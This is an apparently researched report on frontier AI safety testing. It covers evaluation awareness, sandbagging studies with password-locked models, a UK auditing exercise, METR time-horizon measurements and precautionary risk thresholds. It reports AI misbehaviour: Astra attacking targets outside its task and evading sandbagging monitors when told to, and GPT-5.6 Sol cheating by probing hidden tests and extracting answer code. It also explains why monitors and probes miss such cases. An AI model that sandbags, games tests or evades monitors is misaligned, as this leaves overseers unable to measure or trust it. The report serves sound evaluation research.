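OpenAI tried to get around the problem by making the test resemble real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had Sol and Astra each redo the last step, while another model simulated the tools. Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was still about 57 percent when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so awareness that Astra expressed doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a model compared Astra's simulated work with the original, it mistook the simulation for the original 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

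A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets outside the task. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But AISI notes that other companies' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before taking actions outside their task.

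RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report on a December OpenAI post, describes another such case. Models that did more metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

### Models that researchers train to hide an ability

None of this evidence shows a model hiding a dangerous ability unprompted. To study that, researchers train models to do it.

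In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover the ability by further training, as an evaluator who didn't know the password would have to.

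A few good examples were usually enough. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, including some the researchers had locked with different passwords.

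The locked model recovered less of its ability when the examples were poor. With solutions from a weaker model, it outperformed that model but did not reach its own full level, however many solutions the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the ability from poor examples, as long as they weren't too poor and the researchers could recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who would write the examples.

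A locked model has no motive, so it is an imperfect stand-in for one that decides to hold back. It is more like a model whose developer makes it underperform on purpose, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. Developers could also make a model underperform by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that a model trained not to refuse could stop refusing openly but still give deliberately poor answers. Testers who remove refusals before a dangerous-capability test should therefore not assume that the model is now trying to do well.

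### The UK auditing exercise

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. One team prepared five models. Two hid an ability that a password unlocked. The other three were harmless, though two of these had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people, who didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 hours when training was allowed.

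The investigators' estimate of the probability of sandbagging counted as correct if it was at least 90 percent for a model that was hiding an ability, or at most 50 percent for a harmless one.

| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
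| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The investigators judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase they caught one of the two sandbaggers, but they falsely accused all three harmless models in the first and two of the three in the second. Before they could train the models, they wrote that Cedar was the only one they were confident a developer should release. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team probably overstated its confidence.

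The result for Yew depended heavily on what the investigators expected. They could compare Yew with an openly labelled copy of the same small model, but they thought Yew was larger and became suspicious when it did no better than the copy. A developer that expects each new model to be better than the last could make the same mistake.

Reading Cedar's answers turned up nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt was misleading, because it improved some harmless models more than it improved Cedar. *Probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also falsely flagged other models, and the team didn't consider them reliable enough.

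Training on one correct solution worked best. It revealed Cedar's hidden ability. The investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers found after the exercise that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other kinds of task would not have exposed its hidden hacking ability, so evaluators can't rely on the effect Greenblatt and colleagues saw, in which training on one kind of task unlocked hidden ability on others.

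The same training raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, which is partly why the investigators kept wrongly accusing it of sandbagging. This is much less of a problem in a screening test, where testers need to know what a model can do, not why its first score was low. If one example can raise a harmless model's score by 10 points, a malicious user could probably get the same improvement. But the higher score is misleading if the model can pass the test by copying the example. In the exercise, several models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their opponent always made the same moves.

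Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. In the practice round, the investigators caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no harmless models. The results could also be misleading in either direction. A model that chose on its own to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, which the locked models had no need to do, but it might also resist training in a way that a locked model doesn't.

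### Sandbagging on request

Developers can also ask an ordinary model to underperform and see whether anyone notices. OpenAI did this with Astra and found that it could underperform in ways that escaped monitors designed to detect sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

Reading a model's reasoning used to be one of the better ways to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models, and can do much more without writing out any reasoning. Its actions alone may not reveal the underperformance, because a deliberate failure can look like an unintentional one.

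OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer rules than its predecessor. The findings show that Astra can sandbag, but they don't show that it does so unprompted. But if monitors can't catch the model sandbagging when it is told to, they may also miss it sandbagging unprompted, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

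The possibility of sandbagging also casts doubt on ordinary results. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi wondered about sandbagging, though more from a general worry than because of the scores. Chance or a change in training could explain a small drop equally well, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's two responses

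OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research category, meaning an area that needs more study before the company sets capability thresholds. It defines sandbagging as the ability and propensity to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. The definition doesn't require intent, so it would cover a model that underperforms on tests because of a training accident. OpenAI's two potential responses are to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

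A developer that waits for evidence of sandbagging before acting will probably wait too long, because detection is the least reliable step. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging. In a layered scheme, this training belongs in the first layer, because a model that sandbags successfully won't reach the second. Training every version on every screening test would cost more than running the tests alone, but using a single example per test keeps the cost down. The developer needs a correct solution for each example, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

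OpenAI already uses an upper bound for refusals. According to the LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in a biology test as successes. The post argues that this adjustment, rather than greater ability in biology, probably produced the few large rises in Astra's scores. Counting refusals this way is cautious, but it makes progress harder to measure.

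It also works only for failures that testers can recognize as refusals. A sandbagged answer looks like any other wrong answer, so testers would have to count every wrong answer as a possible success, and every model would score 100 percent. A more useful bound might be the score after training on one example. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points with that training but by only 13 with the password, so the trained score would have been a cautious estimate. However, this result comes from one model, which its makers didn't design to resist training.

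## What happens when models pass every cheap test?

When a screening test is saturated, every model passes it and goes on to in-depth testing, so evaluators can't use it to choose which models to test in depth. This differs from the failures described so far, which keep a dangerous model out of in-depth testing.

In the earlier example of 100 model versions, the screening test flagged 17, and the developer caught 7.2 of the 10 dangerous ones on average. A saturated test would flag all 100. If the developer could still run only 17 in-depth tests, it would have to pick versions at random and would catch about 1.5 dangerous ones. It could instead test all 100 with about a sixth of the effort on each. If that lowered the in-depth test's sensitivity from 90 to 30 percent, the developer would catch 3. More false alarms than testers can handle can therefore cause them to miss dangerous versions.

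Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how AI companies had long relied on the argument that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. This argument works only while scores stay low. LAB-Bench, the set of biology research questions mentioned earlier, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent scored by human experts with internet access. With a score that high, the developer can no longer cite the test as evidence that the model is safe, though the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

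### A test suite without enough long tasks

METR's measurements of time horizons show in detail how a good test runs out. The tasks mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time, t:

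p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

To estimate h well, METR needs tasks longer than h as well as shorter ones. If a model completes nearly every task, the curve doesn't fall to 50 percent within the range of the data, and METR has to extrapolate h. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But only 5 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

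Thirty attempts at those five tasks give much less information than attempts at thirty different tasks, because models often either always succeed or always fail at a given task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If a model could do three of the five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such tasks it could do would run from about 15 to 95 percent. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

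### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran the suite on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which Sol cheated.

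| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

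METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. If a model cheats on a task, testers don't find out whether it could have solved the task honestly, so they have to assume an answer to count the run as a success or a failure. Leaving the run out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. As a result, the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, so they would have been unreliable even without the cheating.

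METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. This is a sensible way to judge a typical new model, but the trend is a poor guide to models that depart from it, which safety tests most need to catch.

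METR then wrote harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

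Models have plenty of room to improve on tasks like these. However, METR's researchers had to mark the answers to the evaluation-design task, and a developer can't do that for hundreds of model versions. Open-ended tasks can therefore make models' capabilities measurable again without providing a cheap first layer of tests.

### Testers with days instead of weeks

If every model needs in-depth testing, testers need enough time to do it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its request limit was too low for them to run large or thorough tests in time.

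A few days is too short even for METR's time horizon evaluation, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day. The rest goes into setting up the model, repairing broken tasks and checking for cheating, with several people reviewing each suspicious run. So a model that often cheats takes longer to test and is also harder to measure. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every important release. For some time its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

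Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Buying 40 flaws, the number in BountyBench, would cost $2 million to $4 million at those prices.

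Outside testers can't simply demand better conditions, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", and he attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

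### Treating a model as dangerous by default

A developer that can't determine in time whether a model is dangerous can act as if it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that earlier models had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model had reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's policy, the safeguards include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and extra security.

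OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user. The company treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

In each case the developer added safeguards because no test had produced a reassuring result, instead of following the usual practice of waiting for a worrying one.

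OpenAI then faced the same decision one level higher. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in coding with tools. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before the announcement, after considering these results and expert assessments.

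A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. The second ability is particularly hard to screen for, because a cheap automated test usually has a solution that its designers already know.

Besides pausing some of the work on Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments with limited network access. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

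OpenAI's suspicion proved correct, but one case doesn't show that such suspicions are usually correct. Google had similar doubts about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and eventually dismissed them.

### What precaution costs

If a developer applies strong safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, a dangerous model won't be released without them just because a test was inconclusive. The safeguards may still fail, and users of some harmless models will face restrictions they don't need. A classifier meant to stop bioweapons work may also block a vaccine researcher, and one meant to stop hacking may block someone trying to repair a flaw. The laboratory trial suggested that some developers may have applied safeguards earlier than necessary.

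The drawbacks of precaution are often acceptable for a model that people use through the developer's own servers. The developer can keep the restrictions narrow, exempt trusted users, and relax the rules if better evidence arrives. The drawbacks are much greater for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the only effective precaution may be to withhold the weights.

A developer that has already added safeguards as a precaution may also be less interested in running an expensive uplift trial to learn whether they were necessary. And if every new flagship model gets the same rating by default, outsiders can't tell from the rating which ones are more dangerous.

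The biggest limitation of a precautionary rating is that it doesn't show how close a model is to the next threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without relying on a distinction between models just below that threshold and models just above it. That decision could not show how far the model was from Critical, and OpenAI had a Critical model within seven months. A saturated test can't show that distance either, because High and Critical models both get nearly full marks.

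A developer could apply the same precaution again at the higher threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, but this would be more disruptive because the safeguards for a Critical model also apply during development. Treating every strong model as Critical would slow the developer's own research. That gives it more reason to want a definite answer about whether a model is Critical, though fewer tests can provide one at that level.

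### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has had this difficulty with its threshold for models that automate AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the threshold changed. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had committed to making an "affirmative case" at that point that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it dropped both that threshold and the commitment. It kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

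By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the definition again. It now considers the threshold met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, to double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration, so that progress would probably accelerate further.

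Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much compute and its methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the effort put into it.

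The definition contains numbers that no test produces directly. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its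 own tests of the model.

Six months later, Anthropic's tests were even less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the next report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not believe the pace had doubled.

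METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is 2, well inside that interval. In Anthropic's example, the interval corresponds to an improvement of between 27-fold and about 470-fold in a year.

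Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain too.

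Staff opinion would have given a very different impression, since employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. Outside experts did not forecast well either. thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

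### Who should make the judgment?

In its two reports of 5 November, METR disagreed with Anthropic more about the threshold than about the danger. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". After reading her colleagues' second report, METR's Ajeya Cotra, as quoted by thezvi, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

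In 2025, Anthropic acted on Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. For AI research, it must instead conclude that progress has doubled or soon will. When the evidence is as uncertain as METR found it, this rule makes Anthropic more likely to miss that the threshold has been reached. One defence of the rule is that the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and declaring it reached too early would make it less meaningful.

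Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund report that, by Anthropic's own account, the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because it would then have needed very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy reduces that pressure by requiring less, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the August report concedes several objections to its argument but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

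Some reliance on staff judgment is hard to avoid. Employees see how a model performs over months of real research, which no available test reproduces. They also see unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the estimated acceleration at about 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models.

The judgment is more credible if outsiders can check it, but so far they can do so only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication,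 though it removed nothing.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers speed up too and so increase the risk. He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

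That decision will affect how much outsiders get to see. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold, its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted report covering that model. If it concludes that none has, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi.

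## Which safeguards catch what cheap tests miss?

Developers have several ways to catch dangerous models that their screening tests miss. They can lower the alert threshold, run in-depth tests on a fixed schedule, audit some of the models that passed, try the screening test on a model they know to be dangerous, bring in outside testers, or monitor the model after release. Each works against only some of the failures, and several have little or no published evidence supporting them.

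### How low should the alert be?

A safety buffer protects against a model that becomes dangerous between two full assessments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that these gaps exist because developers can't run evaluations constantly.

Suppose that ability doubles every T months and a developer does a full assessment every n months. Between assessments, ability grows by a factor of 2^(n/T). A model just below the alert threshold today must still be below the dangerous level at the next assessment, so:

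alert threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−n/T)

If ability doubles every four months and assessments happen every six months, ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between assessments. The alert threshold must therefore be about 35 percent of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, it can be about 55 percent.

| Doubling time | Alert level, assessments every 6 months | Alert level, assessments every 3 months |
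|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 50% |
| 4 months | 35% | 59% |
| 7 months | 55% | 74% |

Recent estimates favour the first two rows. In January 2026, METR calculated that the 50 percent time horizon of leading models had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon was doubling about every four months. If a developer set its alert using the older trend, the alert might now be twice as high as it should be.

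Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. If time horizons double every four months and assessments take place every six, the alert threshold should be 14 hours. This lower threshold can also be measured more reliably. METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tests could have shown that a model had crossed 14 hours but not that it had reached 40.

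The calculation assumes that danger can be measured on the same scale as the trend. Time horizons come mostly from programming tasks, and nobody knows how long a time horizon would mean that a model could help a novice make a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, so testers have to use proxies. The formula doesn't work at all on a benchmark scored in percent, because a few points can matter far more in one part of the scale than in another.

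It also assumes steady growth. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. To allow for another jump as large as Mythos Preview's, a developer would have to plan for 13 months of growth instead of 6. With a four-month doubling time, that puts the alert at about 11 percent of the dangerous level. Every new flagship model would probably set off an alert that low, as Google's flagships already do with its cyber alert, and the developer would be back to testing all of them in depth.

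The developer also needs time to respond. If finishing an assessment and adding safeguards takes two months, the buffer has to cover eight months, and the alert threshold drops from 35 to 25 percent.

Some companies get a similar effect with tiered thresholds, such as medium, high and critical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that these tiers lead to safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. A lower tier gives a useful warning only if there is enough time before models reach the next one, and OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months.

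### METR's one-hour limit

In 2024, METR published an example protocol that includes a margin for future growth. It covers models that could do serious harm by themselves, for instance after someone steals them, and leaves risks such as advice on biological weapons to other tests. METR wanted a small team to be able to run it in about a month for a few million dollars.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each level is four times as long as the last, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get L. They then convert this to a horizon in hours:

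H = 4^L / 60

For example, a model might complete all the level 0 tasks, 94 percent at level 1, 80 percent at level 2, 50 percent at level 3, 10 percent at level 4 and none above that. These success rates sum to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

If the horizon is below one hour, METR thinks it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model would pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophic harm. METR thinks the same of training a successor with up to four times the effective compute. It calls this a very conservative bound and says it could not yet defend a more detailed link between scores and risk.

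Because METR expresses the margin in compute, how long it lasts depends on how fast the developer scales up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold margin lasts about seven and a half months. If progress went twice as fast, it would last less than four months. A developer that follows the protocol has to test again before it exceeds the margin, whereas a buffer set in months would become too small if progress sped up.

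METR also accounts for chance. If a developer needs to be 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold and the confidence interval includes the threshold, it must either run all the tasks again to narrow the interval or treat the model as above the threshold. This is useful for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard estimate of its horizon was 11.3 hours, below the 14-hour alert in the illustration above, but the interval ran up to 40 hours, where the hypothetical danger began.

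Averaging success rates can hide unusual models. In one of METR's examples, a model completes 70 percent of day-long tasks and nothing longer, and its horizon score is 8.2 hours. Another completes 20 percent of month-long tasks, such as finding a network flaw and using it to build a botnet, but is unreliable on short tasks, so its score is only 2.8 hours. An attacker who can retry many times might prefer the second model. METR asks testers to check whether the pattern of successes looks normal, and it hopes to replace the single score with separate ones for different risks. It also says that nobody has verified experimentally that the score rises smoothly with compute or corresponds to danger.

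Developers can no longer use the one-hour limit to clear a leading model, because METR's later measurements put the best models' horizons at many hours, though they define the horizon somewhat differently. METR expected developers to outgrow the protocol. When a model crosses the limit, METR often recommends pausing to build better tests, since expensive safeguards might address risks that don't exist. But it warns that developers writing new tests at that point will be under intense pressure to get the result they want.

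### Testing on a schedule

Scheduled tests take place whatever the scores are, so they help when a trigger doesn't fire. This can happen when a model gains new tools without further training or improves through many small updates.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares several developers' testing schedules. Microsoft checks covered models at least every six months, partly to measure gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. If performance doubles every four months, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, so the sixfold condition would trigger an earlier test only if performance jumped suddenly.

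These schedules mostly apply to the first layer. Microsoft's six-monthly check is a screening test, and a model gets a deeper assessment only if it demonstrates frontier capabilities. The schedule makes sure someone runs the screening test, which would solve the problem of the forgotten model version, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong skill or the model is sandbagging.

Scheduled in-depth tests would protect against more failures, but firm commitments to them are hard to find. OpenAI promises periodic deep dives without saying how often. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, but its policy does not specify which tests each report needs.

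Even if a developer tests in depth every six months, an average of three months will pass between a dangerous version appearing at a random time and the next in-depth test. With a four-month doubling time, the developer's best model could improve by a factor of 1.7 in that time. The dangerous version could also be on the market for most of those three months.

A testing schedule only helps if the developer keeps to it. Anthropic plans to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. This review could find late or incomplete tests like those Anthropic reported in 2024, but it would not assess the quality of the tests, because the policy limits it to procedure.

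### Auditing the models that passed

A developer can also audit the screening test by giving the in-depth test to some models that passed screening. If the developer chooses them at random, the audit can find a dangerous model regardless of why screening missed it, as long as the in-depth test can detect the danger.

Auditing a few of the model versions that pass the screening test is unlikely to reveal a dangerous one. In the earlier example of 100 versions, 83 pass and 2 of those are dangerous. If the developer audits 8 of the 83, the sample will include a dangerous version about 18 percent of the time. The in-depth test catches 90 percent of the dangerous versions it is run on, so the developer finds one about one time in six. The developer would need 27 audits to have an even chance of finding one, which is more than the 17 in-depth tests the scheme already requires.

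Audits are more useful for measuring the miss rate over time. If the developer audits 8 unflagged versions in each of ten similar rounds, it has about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one miss and finds fewer than two on average. If the screening test were much worse and flagged only 4 of every 10 dangerous versions, the same 80 audits would find about five misses. Without audits, the developer couldn't tell from its records which of the two screening tests it had.

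This assumes that the screening test performs equally well in every round, which is doubtful when models change quickly. The developer should also spread its audits over different model families, because eight versions of one model might all be safe or all be dangerous.

To catch a dangerous version now, it is better to audit suspicious cases, such as models that scored just below the alert threshold, had unusual training data, or made expert testers uneasy, as GPT-4o's sycophantic update did before its release. If both missed versions are among the 20 highest-scoring unflagged ones, auditing 8 of those 20 would find at least one of them more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random audit.

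Auditing only the versions that look suspicious works poorly for a model that hides its ability well, since its score may be far below the threshold. These audits also can't give a simple estimate of the miss rate, because the chosen versions aren't typical of those that passed. A developer that can run eight audits might reasonably use five on suspicious versions and three on randomly chosen ones, and count the results from the random audits separately.

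A policy at G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, shows why random audits are useful. G42 presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves a great deal of work, but if the benchmarks leave out the dangerous skill, the comparison won't reveal the mistake. Occasional in-depth tests of models presumed safe could catch it.

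No developer appears to have published results from random in-depth audits of models that passed its screening tests. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed something similar, using uplift trials as spot checks, but had no results to report.

### Planting a dangerous model

Developers could measure a screening test's sensitivity more directly by running it on models they know have the dangerous capability. If the test clears one of these models, they have found a miss without having to search for it.

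The easiest models to use for checking a screening test are those that in-depth tests have already found dangerous. For example, OpenAI could remove the safeguards from GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, and run its screening tests on it. But a very strong model is an easy case, and the tests might flag Astra yet miss a model that is barely above the threshold or good at only one dangerous skill. Intermediate versions from a training run would be harder and more informative cases.

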